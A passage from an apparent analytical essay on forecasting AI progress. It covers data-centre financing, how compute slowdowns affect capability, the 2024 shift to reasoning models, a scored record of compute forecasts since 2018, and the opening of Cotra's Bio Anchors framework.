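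Lenders will want to know whether the data centres earn enough. *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself* (Hong, 2026), an article in Fortune, reports the research firm Gartner's estimate that data centres need $8.5 trillion of revenue in total by 2030 and will get at most $3.6 trillion.

So far, though, investors have been willing to pay in advance. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines Anthropic, which announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Investors have since committed nearly $50 billion of debt to it. The largest part, $34.5 billion, pays for AI chips that Anthropic leases for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, guarantees most of this debt, but investors also lent $4.5 billion without a guarantee, at 8.5% interest rather than the 5.75% on the guaranteed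 debt. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth.

This evidence is compatible with the Bank's warning. Supplier guarantees make large loans possible, but they also mean that a fall in AI revenue would hurt suppliers and lenders at the same time. Demand has been strong enough to prevent such a fall. Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $47 billion by May 2026, and Bogaart and colleagues report an estimate that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year while supply grew three- to fourfold.

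Long construction times also keep spending steady for a year or two. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build and, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, costs $38 billion up front. At the end of September, Alphabet alone had $924 billion of future purchase commitments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers continued growth in training compute technically feasible until 2030, but investors still have to decide each year whether to pay for it.

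### What a slowdown would do to capability

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate what happens to METR's time horizon if compute grows more slowly. Their model starts with a power law:

h = k·(A·F)^γ

Here h is the 50% time horizon, A is the gain from algorithmic progress, F is training compute, and k and γ are constants. Algorithms improve according to a standard economic model of research:

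dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)·R^λ

R is the compute that researchers use for experiments, and λ and β are positive constants. A larger β means that new ideas become harder to find more quickly as methods improve. If R grows steadily, A settles at a growth rate λ/β times that of R. If F and R both grow at a rate n, the growth rate of the time horizon is

γ·(1 + λ/β)·n

Every term except n is constant, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Algorithmic progress doesn't make up for the slowdown, because experiments need compute too.

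If the time horizon doubles every seven months while compute grows fivefold a year, the model implies that slowing compute growth to 2.5-fold a year would lengthen the doubling time to about 12 months. If budgets stopped rising and only price-performance improved, the doubling time would be about 28 months.

To test the power law, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, since models in the same family use nearly the same methods. After allowing for differences between families and benchmarks, a single slope explained about 91% of the remaining variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. The trend flattened somewhat at the largest sizes. Adjusting for how efficiently each model divided its compute between size and data reduced the flattening and raised the share explained to 95%. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the test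 decisive, because it covers only two families and shows some flattening.

The forecast uses OpenAI's projection of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, an AI that can complete one-month tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Higher standards bring longer delays because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins.

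The forecast's dates already look late. METR's November 2026 estimate of the length of tasks AI can complete, about a working week, is roughly two doublings short of a working month, so even the old seven-month doubling time would lead to one-month tasks in early 2028. The forecast started from the slower 2019–2025 trend, but an outdated starting point doesn't refute the link between compute and progress.

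Kaplan's disclosure that most Claude models of 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP more directly challenges a forecast based on training compute alone. It fits more easily with this model, in which Anthropic's growing compute budget could have gone to experiments that improved its algorithms. The model leaves out research labour. An extension that includes it gives the same result if growth in labour and compute slows together, but excludes the case in which AI does enough of the research to speed up progress without more chips.

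### When developers choose to wait

Developers can also depart from the trend on purpose. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. He said Anthropic wanted the time to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay.

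If training compute grows fivefold a year, it grows by a factor of about 1.2 in six weeks. A six-week delay probably has a much smaller effect on capabilities. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

A short delay to one large run leaves most of the research process in place. Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research, and its competitors have not matched the delay. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* finds that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai used most of their research compute for work other than final training runs, such as experiments. If Anthropic divides its compute similarly, most of it stays in use while the large run is delayed.

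A limit that every leading developer followed would have a much larger effect, but a curve fitted to past compute cannot predict whether they will agree on one. Fitzgerald's trillion-dollar forecast for 2027 is conditional on no serious "pacing" of the AI market.

### Moore's law also needed rising effort

Defenders of compute trends reply that Moore's law was never purely a regularity of technology either. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) measured research effort as semiconductor research spending divided by the wages of skilled workers. It found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took about 18 times as much research effort by 2014 as in the early 1970s. Chip density kept growing at a steady rate only because companies kept spending more on research.

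The industry also coordinated its spending. From the 1990s until 2016, semiconductor companies published shared roadmaps of which technical problems they had to solve by which year. Equipment makers could invest in the next generation of tools because they expected chip makers to need them on schedule. Moore's law was partly a plan that the industry carried out. Long-term purchase commitments now give AI's suppliers a similar assurance of demand.

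This reply shows that a trend can last for decades even if sustaining it takes more and more money. But the cost of an AI training run is rising much faster. An 18-fold rise over about four decades is roughly 7% a year, which a growing industry can finance from its sales. At 3.5-fold a year, the cost of a training run rises 18-fold in about two years and four months.

Research spending also had more lasting effects than spending on training compute. It produced chip designs and manufacturing methods that the industry could keep using, so a year of flat budgets would still have brought improvements. Most of the growth in training compute comes from using more chips for longer, which a developer has to pay for again with every run. The difference is one of degree, but large enough that forecasters should treat the two trends differently. A web tool by Whitfill and colleagues separates them.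 It assumes that price-performance keeps improving at its 2018 to 2025 rate, but users have to enter their own path for spending.

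## What happens to a trend when the main source of progress changes?

Developers can move their training budget from one kind of training to another that has its own growth rate and limits. AI has gone through two changes of this kind since 2010. A line fitted to the years of ever larger pretraining runs shows how much those runs raised capability, but not how fast reinforcement learning could grow or when that growth would stop.

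### The changes of 2010 and 2024

Until about 2010, training compute grew roughly as fast as chips improved. In 2022, Jaime Sevilla and colleagues gathered figures for more than 100 notable AI systems and found that training compute had doubled about every 20 months before about 2010 and about every six months afterwards. Researchers had found that neural networks ran well on graphics processors and kept improving as they got larger, which gave companies a reason to pay for more chips and longer runs. A forecaster who extended the old trend from 2010 to 2020 would have expected training compute to grow 64-fold. At the new rate, it grew a million-fold, although chips were not improving any faster.

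The second change came in 2024. The news site Transformer reports in *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that each numbered GPT model had used about 100 times the training compute of the one before, and that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP to continue the pattern. Instead, in September OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. As Kaplan's figures showed, reinforcement learning could now raise capability substantially while pretraining loss did not change.

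### Did capabilities speed up?

Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, though it warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests for acceleration more thoroughly, using four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. On WeirdML, a model has five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools.

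Frequent releases can look like faster progress, so Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways:

- only models that set a record on release
- the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind
- a value for every day, holding each record constant until a new model beat it
- a value for every day, with straight lines drawn between records

Epoch AI then fitted eight curves to each version. The curves included a single straight line, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, an exponential, and a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. Epoch AI judged them by hindcasting, as Nagy and colleagues did, and gave most weight to errors over the next six months.

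Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, however Epoch AI prepared the data. Across these three, separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best forecasts. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the test can't determine the growth rate precisely. On the fourth measure, WeirdML, a single straight line did best. Reinforcement learning may have helped less under that benchmark's tight limits, but a break would also be hard to detect because the series has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

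The three measures that sped up consist mostly of programming and mathematics. A computer can check the answers in both, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI cautions that progress in other abilities may not have sped up as much.

Reasoning models may not explain all of the acceleration. In Epoch AI's table of scores, the best non-reasoning model's score barely rose between March 2023 (GPT-4, at 126.2) and February 2024 (Claude 3 Opus, at 126.5). A year later GPT-4.5, also a non-reasoning model, scored 137.6. GPT-4's score has an error range of about nine points, so the flat year may be partly noise. Still, progress in non-reasoning models seems to have sped up too, and the acceleration is estimated to have begun in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models.

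### How much did reasoning add?

Epoch AI's Anson Ho and Arden Berg expressed the gain from reasoning as an amount of pretraining compute. They fitted an S-shaped curve relating training compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's GPT models, and used it to estimate how much compute an ordinary model would need to match o1. Dividing this by GPT-4o's actual compute gave a gain of about ninefold on GPQA Diamond, a science benchmark. Their estimates for Claude models ranged from no gain to 100-fold, with a central value of about tenfold.

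When effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a tenfold gain equals about ten months of progress. A single gain of that size would raise the capability line once without making it steeper. To sustain a faster pace for two years, developers needed further gains from more reinforcement learning, longer reasoning or something else.

Customers also pay for part of the improvement each time they use a model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended reasoning, so Ho and Berg could separate the effect of training from the effect of extended reasoning. Each contributed about half of the gain on a logarithmic scale, but extended reasoning made the model write 10 to 20 times as much text.

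These estimates are rough because they assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added, which Anthropic has only hinted at, and because they leave out other improvements in methods. The gain depends on the task. About a tenth of the benchmarks Ho and Berg examined showed essentially no improvement, and reasoning models did little better than other models at creative writing or at guessing where a photograph was taken.

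### Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI tested the older approach once more with GPT-4.5, a very large pretrained model released in February 2025. Josh You of Epoch AI told the publication Transformer that he believes OpenAI found the model worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. GPT-5, released in August, did better than GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks and probably used less training compute.

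Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains the reversal with illustrative figures. Developers used to put about 100 times as much compute into pretraining as into later training, for example $200 million for pretraining and $2 million for later training. With the new reasoning techniques, they could get the same performance from $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training, which would cut the cost of the final run from $202 million to $22 million.

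OpenAI could have applied these techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5 and probably got a better one. Epoch AI thinks this would have taken more experiments, training data and time than OpenAI could spare while Anthropic was ahead in coding. Progress was still expensive despite the smaller final run. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute, which includes experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

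GPT-5 was an extreme case of a broader pattern. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute. The compute used in the largest training runs grew fivefold a year, or 56-fold over the same period, but models that used more compute, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, weren't clearly better than their rivals.

### A temporary burst

Compute for reinforcement learning could grow quickly because it started small. Suppose a developer spends 100 units of compute on pretraining and one on reinforcement learning, and increases the amount for reinforcement learning tenfold every four months. After eight months, both use 100 units. From then on, compute for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the whole budget, unless the developer takes compute away from pretraining. The table assumes that the budget grows fivefold a year from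 that point, or about 1.7-fold every four months.

| Month | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning | Total | Growth of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 101 | |
| 4 | 100 | 10 | 110 | 10-fold |
| 8 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 10-fold |
| 12 | 171 | 171 | 342 | 1.7-fold |
| 16 | 292 | 292 | 585 | 1.7-fold |

In the first eight months, reinforcement learning grows 100-fold while the total only doubles. Another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning would take the total from 200 to 1,100.

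Suppose also that each tenfold increase in either kind of training adds four points to a capability index. Reinforcement learning adds eight points in the first eight months, a rate of 12 a year. After that, both kinds of training grow fivefold a year and together add 5.6 points a year. Extending the line from the first eight months would therefore predict more than twice the progress that occurs in the next year. The developer keeps the eight points, so it reaches later milestones sooner, but the trend isn't permanently steeper.

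Developers followed the first part of this example fairly closely. Epoch AI's Josh You reports that o3, released four months after o1, used ten times as much training compute, almost certainly meaning reinforcement learning compute. He cites an estimate that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1 took about 20% as much compute as pretraining its base model, so it could grow only fivefold before matching pretraining. In January 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that every company was still spending little on reinforcement learning and that raising spending from $0.1 million to $1 million brought huge gains. In July, xAI presented Grok 4 with a chart in which reinforcement learning used about as much compute as pretraining.

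Josh You expected the growth of reinforcement learning to slow within about a year, and thought that progress in reasoning models might slow with it. A shortage of suitable problems could also hold back progress. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* points out that a model that learns only whether its final answer was right gains at most one bit of information per attempt. If an attempt runs to more than 10,000 tokens, that is less than 0.0001 bits per token, and longer tasks lower the ratio further. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* suggested that the exceptional gains of the previous two years could soon slow.

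The second part of the example didn't come true for capability. The best ECI score rose 13 points in the year after o1-mini, from 137 to 150, and 16 points the following year, when GPT-6 Astra reached 166. Developers don't publish how fast their reinforcement learning compute grew, but if that growth slowed, something else made up for it.

Improved pretraining probably contributed to OpenAI's recent progress. Mowshowitz concludes from the company's loss data that its progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and reasoning, and that pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3 in February 2026. This fits Epoch AI's expectation that OpenAI would return to larger runs once it had learned to scale up later training. But the loss data can't confirm that the runs were larger, since better methods also lower loss.

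### Does each change break the forecast?

This history may mean that a forecast holds only as long as the source of progress behind it. The record of 2010 supports this, as does training compute after GPT-4. The capability trend also broke. A forecaster in April 2024 who expected the ECI to rise 8 points a year would have predicted about 147 for September 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 166, which is 19 points higher, or more than two years of progress at the old rate.

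Lawmakers face the same difficulty when they write rules around one input. Caputo (2025) argues in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that most planned laws on advanced AI treat the scale of pretraining as the bottleneck to monitor, and that the move to reasoning models undermines those laws.

The other reading is that a capability trend already averages over such changes, since it includes the results of every input. This is plausible because developers put their next dollar where it brings the largest gain, so when one method slows down, they move money and researchers to another. Capability can then grow more steadily than the contribution of any single method, as long as another productive method exists.

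The record since September 2024 favours this second reading. OpenAI's loss hardly moved for more than a year after that date and then fell steeply, but the ECI shows no matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis from a lightly reviewed METR note that could explain the mismatch, which is that models may differ in how well they use additional output tokens. If this is right, two models can gain differently from the same amount of extra reasoning, and a lower loss need not bring a proportional rise in benchmark scores.

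When Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, it seemed to bring six months of progress in two months on the company's internal index. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought the most likely explanations were chance and an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic couldn't keep repeating. In June, Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 on the public ECI, within two points of the trend line that began with o1-mini.

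A steady industry trend can also hide breaks at individual companies. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, observed in November 2026 that the 2024 speed-up was in OpenAI's models, which then led the field. Progress in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor of about two in late 2025, and they later took the lead. The industry's best score sped up only once because the lead passed from one company's faster trend to another's. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's speed-up came from the same expansion of reinforcement learning as OpenAI's, but later. Many people instead attribute it to AI agents helping with research, the subject of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

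The averaging view therefore has good support since 2024, but it failed in 2024, when the slope of the capability trend nearly doubled. Growth has since been steady for two years while the mix of methods changed once or twice, but that is a short record. A forecaster has reason to prefer a capability trend to a trend in any one input, and to allow for a slope as low as the one before 2024.

OpenAI's recent gains in pretraining may be another burst. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied the accumulated research all at once, with plenty of unused compute. If so, pretraining progress should slow once the backlog runs out. But Pachocki thinks a similar wave of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

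## How well have forecasts of AI inputs held up since 2018?

Predictions about AI's inputs are easier to check than predictions about its capabilities, and some are now old enough to check. The best known, OpenAI's 2018 trend in training compute, broke down almost immediately. Later forecasts have mostly missed by much smaller factors, though recent ones are hard to score because developers are secretive.

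### OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated the training compute of 15 well-known AI systems. Where a publication described the network in enough detail, OpenAI counted the operations for one training example and multiplied by the number of examples processed. Otherwise it multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the training time, usually assuming the chips ran at a third of full speed. The two methods agreed to within 10% for AlexNet, and OpenAI aimed to estimate each system's compute to within a factor of two or three.

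Training compute grew more than 300,000-fold from AlexNet in 2012 to the Go-playing system AlphaGo Zero in 2017, doubling every 3.4 months. Chips improved in those years, but most of the growth came from researchers who found ways to run more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. AlexNet's designers used two graphics processors, and a later project used 800.

OpenAI thought the trend could continue for several more years, because the largest runs used hardware worth less than $10 million while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. It added that past growth doesn't show how long a trend will last. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, was less cautious and told a committee of the US Congress that he expected the trend to last five more years.

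In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) estimated how long the growth in compute used by the largest AI experiments could remain affordable. He put the computing cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million. If compute grew tenfold a year and its price fell tenfold every four to 12 years, the cost of the largest experiment would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. A technology company able to spend $20 billion on one experiment would reach its limit in about four years, and the US government, spending 1% of GDP, would do so in five to six. Much cheaper specialised chips might add three or four years, so Carey concluded that the trend could last at most 3.5 to ten years.

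OpenAI's compute trend ended long before anyone reached those limits. Lyzhov (2021), in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, found that the compute of the largest training run doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, whereas the trend implied about ten doublings. Over Brockman's five years, the trend would have brought a 200,000-fold increase. GPT-4, released in March 2023, used only about 130 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, by Epoch AI's estimate.

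Carey was right that the trend couldn't last, and he had warned that it might stop early for other reasons. He calculated that if it continued, the largest run would reach about 6 × 10^26 FLOP by early 2022. The largest known run came close to that figure only in July 2025, with Grok 4, so the increase took seven years instead of three and a half. His ceiling on private spending has held up less well. He based it on the research budgets of Amazon and Google, which were then about $20 billion a year each. You estimates that Anthropic alone now spends close to $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure, though not on a single experiment.

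In *AI and Compute*, a 2022 report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington, Lohn and Musser extended OpenAI's trend line to show that it could not continue. On that trend, one leading model would cost as much as the entire US GDP by June 2026. If the computation that a dollar buys doubled every four years, the date would move only to November 2026, and if it doubled every two years, to May 2027. The supply of chips would run out sooner. By the end of 2025, a single model would need every graphics processor in every data centre for three years. Even large errors in these estimates shift the dates by only months, because anything that doubles every 3.4 months grows tenfold in less than a year.

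Lohn and Musser meant this as proof that growth in compute had to slow, and they saw signs that it already had. They were right that it had slowed, but wrong to expect only modest increases afterwards. By Epoch AI's estimates, the compute used in the largest known training run grew about 22-fold in the two years between GPT-4 and xAI's Grok 3. Their estimate for GPT-4 was good. More than a year before its release, they calculated that training it would take at least 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch AI later estimated 2.1 × 10^25. This was partly luck, because they simply assumed that GPT-4 would be a hundred times the size of GPT-3, and OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size.

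### Why the estimate changed to six months

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) used data on 123 systems, running to early 2022, and found that training compute had doubled every 5.6 months since 2010, with a range of 5.0 to 6.2. Starting in 2012 instead made almost no difference to the estimate, but changing the end date made much more. For the years from AlexNet to the end of 2017, the larger dataset gives a doubling time of 3.7 months, nearly the same as OpenAI's estimate. OpenAI had measured that period correctly, but growth slowed just after it ended.

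The treatment of outliers also affected estimates of how fast compute grew. From late 2015, a few large companies trained models with 10 to 100 times as much compute as others used. Sevilla and colleagues fitted a separate trend to these models and found that their compute doubled every 9.9 months, while compute for the other models doubled every 5.7 months. A single line that starts among ordinary models and ends at AlphaGo Zero climbs from the lower group to the upper one, so it looks steeper than either group's trend. Sevilla and colleagues admit that they first chose the large models by intuition and justified the choice with a statistical threshold afterwards, and they aren't confident in the distinction.

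Small differences in doubling time lead to large differences in compute over eight years. Compute grows about 300 million-fold if it doubles every 3.4 months, 65,000-fold if it doubles every six months, and about 800-fold if it doubles every ten. The table extends each rate to July 2025 and compares the result with Epoch AI's estimate of 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4. One column starts from AlphaGo Zero in October 2017, and the other from the end of the large-model line in early 2022.

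| Doubling time | Error, starting from AlphaGo Zero | Error, starting from the 2022 line |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months | 55,000-fold too high | 7-fold too high |
| 6 months | 15-fold too high | 5-fold too low |
| 10 months | 5-fold too low | 36-fold too low |

A six-month doubling time gives the best forecasts overall, but the starting point also matters a great deal. AlphaGo Zero was so large for its time that a line drawn from it starts too high. The 2022 line describes typical large models, so a record-breaking run should lie somewhat above it. A forecaster in 2022 predicting the largest runs had good reason to choose the ten-month rate, which was fitted to the largest models, but it turned out to be much too slow.

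### The estimates since 2022

Sevilla later helped to found Epoch AI, which has kept the data up to date. After counting the models released up to 2023, Epoch AI wrote that the largest would pass 10^26 FLOP in 2024 if compute continued to grow fourfold a year. Grok 3 was the first model in its dataset to do so, in February 2025, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. The forecast date was slightly too early, but Grok 3 was larger than the trend implied. Fourfold yearly growth from GPT-4 gives about 3 × 10^26 FLOP by that month.

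Epoch AI currently estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Its 90% range is fourfold to sixfold a year, so the six-month figure is at the slow end. Compounded over eight years, that range becomes 65,000-fold to 1.7 million-fold.

Public evidence for this growth is thinner after mid-2025. If the largest training run had grown fivefold per year from Grok 4, it would have reached 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by July 2026, but Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run in its summary that month. Either the largest runs stopped growing for a year, or developers published too little for outsiders to detect the growth.

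Growth over a short period can mislead forecasters about other inputs too. Newly sold AI computing power grew sixfold in 2023, and a forecaster who extended that rate for two more years would have expected a 36-fold increase. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports a slower rate since then, which implies only about a sixfold increase over those two years.

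### What the superforecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with an excellent record on earlier forecasting questions, and 89 experts on subjects related to existential risk. Three questions concerned AI's inputs. One asked for the lowest price of a fixed amount of computing speed by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050, and another asked for the most that anyone would spend on compute for a single AI experiment by the same dates. The third asked by what factor, by the end of 2024 and 2030, training efficiency in image recognition would have improved since AlexNet.

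Rose Hadshar and the institute compared the superforecasters' median answers with the inputs to "Bio Anchors" and with Epoch AI's estimates for 2023. The superforecasters had expected more expensive hardware and lower spending than Cotra had. Some of their forecasts for 2024 were already wrong in 2023, even though they made them two years after Cotra made hers and were predicting an earlier date than she was.

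The price and spending questions are about records, either the lowest price or the highest spending so far. A forecast of a record can be proven wrong before its target date only if the actual record has already passed it, so these misses were underestimates of progress. The superforecasters were more optimistic than Cotra about algorithms, but estimates of algorithmic progress still differ too much to score those forecasts.

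### Thirty models above 10^26 FLOP

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) made a more detailed forecast. It first projected the largest training run from investment, chip price-performance and the length of runs. It then assumed that other models' training compute, relative to the largest, would be distributed roughly as it had been since 2010, and that the number of notable models would grow 18% a year. The median result was 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. For the start of 2027, a conservative scenario gave about 10 and an aggressive one about 80. Versions built on the same training run count as one model.

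Epoch AI also tested its method on past data. Using only data up to 2022, its predictions for the number of new models in 2024 were off by an average of five across four compute thresholds. Using data up to 2019, they were off by an average of 8.5.

The known models fall far short of 30. Epoch AI's list from about mid-2025 has 33 models above 10^25 FLOP but only two above 10^26, Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4. The figure for Opus 4, 1.5 × 10^26, is speculative and now looks doubtful, since Kaplan disclosed that public estimates for Claude models had typically been too high. Grok 4 would add one more if it counts as a new training run. For the median forecast to come true, developers would have had to release more than 25 further models above 10^26 FLOP in about a year and a half, and Anthropic, one of the most active, made most of its 2026 models with less compute than that. Other leading developers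 rarely publish their figures, so outsiders can't complete the count, but the conservative scenario's 10 looks more likely than 30.

That scenario assumed disappointing progress and a halt to investment growth, and neither has happened. In the median scenario, the hardware for the largest run cost about $3 billion at the start of 2025 and tripled each year, reaching $27 billion at the start of 2027. Epoch AI now reports that the largest AI data centres are approaching a gigawatt, which costs about $38 billion including the buildings. The investment forecast seems roughly right, though the model count is probably too high. Developers have bought the computing power but used much of it for experiments and for serving customers.

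This matters to regulators because some of them use training compute to decide which models to supervise. Epoch AI warned that a fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP would soon cover hundreds of models. But IT之家 reports that Anthropic's McCandlish thinks this threshold could miss some highly capable models, and that the company has recommended since June 2026 that lawmakers lower it to 10^25 FLOP.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a rival forecast from the Centre for the Governance of AI, predicts 103 to 306 models above the lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's list has 33 such models, so the count would have to grow by about 38% a year to reach the low end of that range and 89% a year to reach the high end.

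### The record by input and by length

| Forecast | Data | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2018 | 15 systems, 2012–2017 | 3.4-month doubling could last several more years | Less than one doubling in three years |
| Carey, July 2018 | OpenAI's trend, hardware prices and budgets | Trend ends within 3.5 to 10 years | Ended almost at once |
| Lohn and Musser, 2022 | OpenAI's trend, prices and chip sales | Growth slows, with modest increases in compute | Slower than 3.4 months, but about fivefold a year |
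| Superforecasters, October 2022 | Judgement | Hardware price and largest spending by end of 2024 | Some forecasts overtaken by 2023 |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Models released up to 2023 | Largest model passes 10^26 FLOP in 2024 | February 2025 |
| Epoch AI, May 2025 | Notable models since 2010 | About 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by start of 2027 | Probably fewer |

Hardware prices have been the easiest input to forecast. Price-performance has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023, or tenfold in just under six years, which is within Carey's range of four to 12 years. Epoch AI assumed 1.3-fold a year in its 2025 projection, which would be too low by a factor of only 1.5 after three years. Lohn and Musser's main assumption, a doubling every four years, would be too low by a factor of two over the same period. Both errors are far smaller than the 55,000-fold error in the table of doubling times.

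Forecasters have underestimated spending more often than they have overestimated it. The superforecasters' estimates proved too low within a year, and Carey's $20 billion ceiling was low for an industry that now spends hundreds of billions. Training compute is harder to predict than hardware prices or spending because it depends on both, as well as on the share of chips a developer devotes to one run. The number of models above a compute threshold is even harder to predict because it also depends on how many developers choose to train models of that size.

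Longer forecasts have generally done worse, but OpenAI's trend failed within its first three years. It was based on about five years of data, and the last model in that data was exceptional. The six-month estimate used 12 years of data and many more models, and growth has stayed close to it since.

### How much depends on undisclosed compute

The outcomes in this record are estimates. Epoch AI grades its confidence in the figures for the 33 models on its 2025 list. Only nine models have high-precision estimates, and none of those comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Fourteen have low-precision estimates. Epoch AI classes the other ten as speculative and gives no number for eight of them.

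For some closed models, Epoch AI infers training compute from benchmark scores. It fits a curve to models whose compute is known and reads off the amount that matches the closed model's scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high. The method also tends to overestimate compute for newer models, because better algorithms let them reach the same scores with less, so Epoch AI declined to use it for Gemini 2.0 Pro.

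Such errors affect growth rates less than they affect counts of models above a threshold. If estimates for 2020 were correct but those for 2025 were four times too high, true growth over the five years would be 3.8-fold a year instead of fivefold, and the doubling time would be 6.2 months instead of 5.2, still far from OpenAI's 3.4 months. But a model that used 6 × 10^25 FLOP would be wrongly counted as above the 10^26 threshold if its estimate were too high by the average factor of 2.2. A few such mistakes could change the count by a large proportion when only a handful of models are above the threshold.

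### How much eight and a half years can show

The period from May 2018 to December 2026 fits four non-overlapping two-year forecasts but only one five-year forecast. Even four successful two-year forecasts would be weak evidence, since a method that works half the time would achieve them by chance about 6% of the time. The record includes a failure in the first two-year period.

These years also all fall within one long expansion of AI investment, so although growth in training compute paused after AlphaGo Zero, no forecast has been tested against a sustained fall in spending. Nor are the forecasts independent. Carey's forecast and Lohn and Musser's both started from OpenAI's trend, and most later work uses Epoch AI's data, so one error in those data could affect several forecasts and the outcomes used to judge them. Sarma and colleagues recommend that several independent institutions test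 influential models and compare their predictions with outcomes.

Epoch AI's 2025 projection will provide another five-year test, with three scenarios of 61, 235 and 528 models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP by 2030. Scoring these scenarios depends on disclosures like Anthropic's, which McCandlish said the company made even though doing so hurt it competitively.

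## How do errors grow when a forecast runs from computing power to capability?

To forecast capability from AI's inputs, a forecaster must also estimate how much effective compute the capability needs. The best-known attempt is "Bio Anchors", Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. It gave a median date of about 2050 for transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution. Many forecasters now expect such AI one or two decades sooner. Cotra put a number on every step, so later writers could look for the step that caused the difference.

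### From the brain to a date

Cotra asked when a developer would be able to afford the training compute for a transformative model. She first estimated how much compute the training would take with 2020 methods. Nobody had built such a model, so she used the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation had gone into "training" it. Epoch AI's summary of her report lists her six answers, which she called anchors.

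| Anchor | Assumption about the training compute needed | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What one brain performs from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A network as powerful as the brain, with feedback within 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | The same power, with one parameter per byte of the human genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | As for short horizon, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
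| Long horizon | As for short horizon, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | What all nervous systems have performed since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
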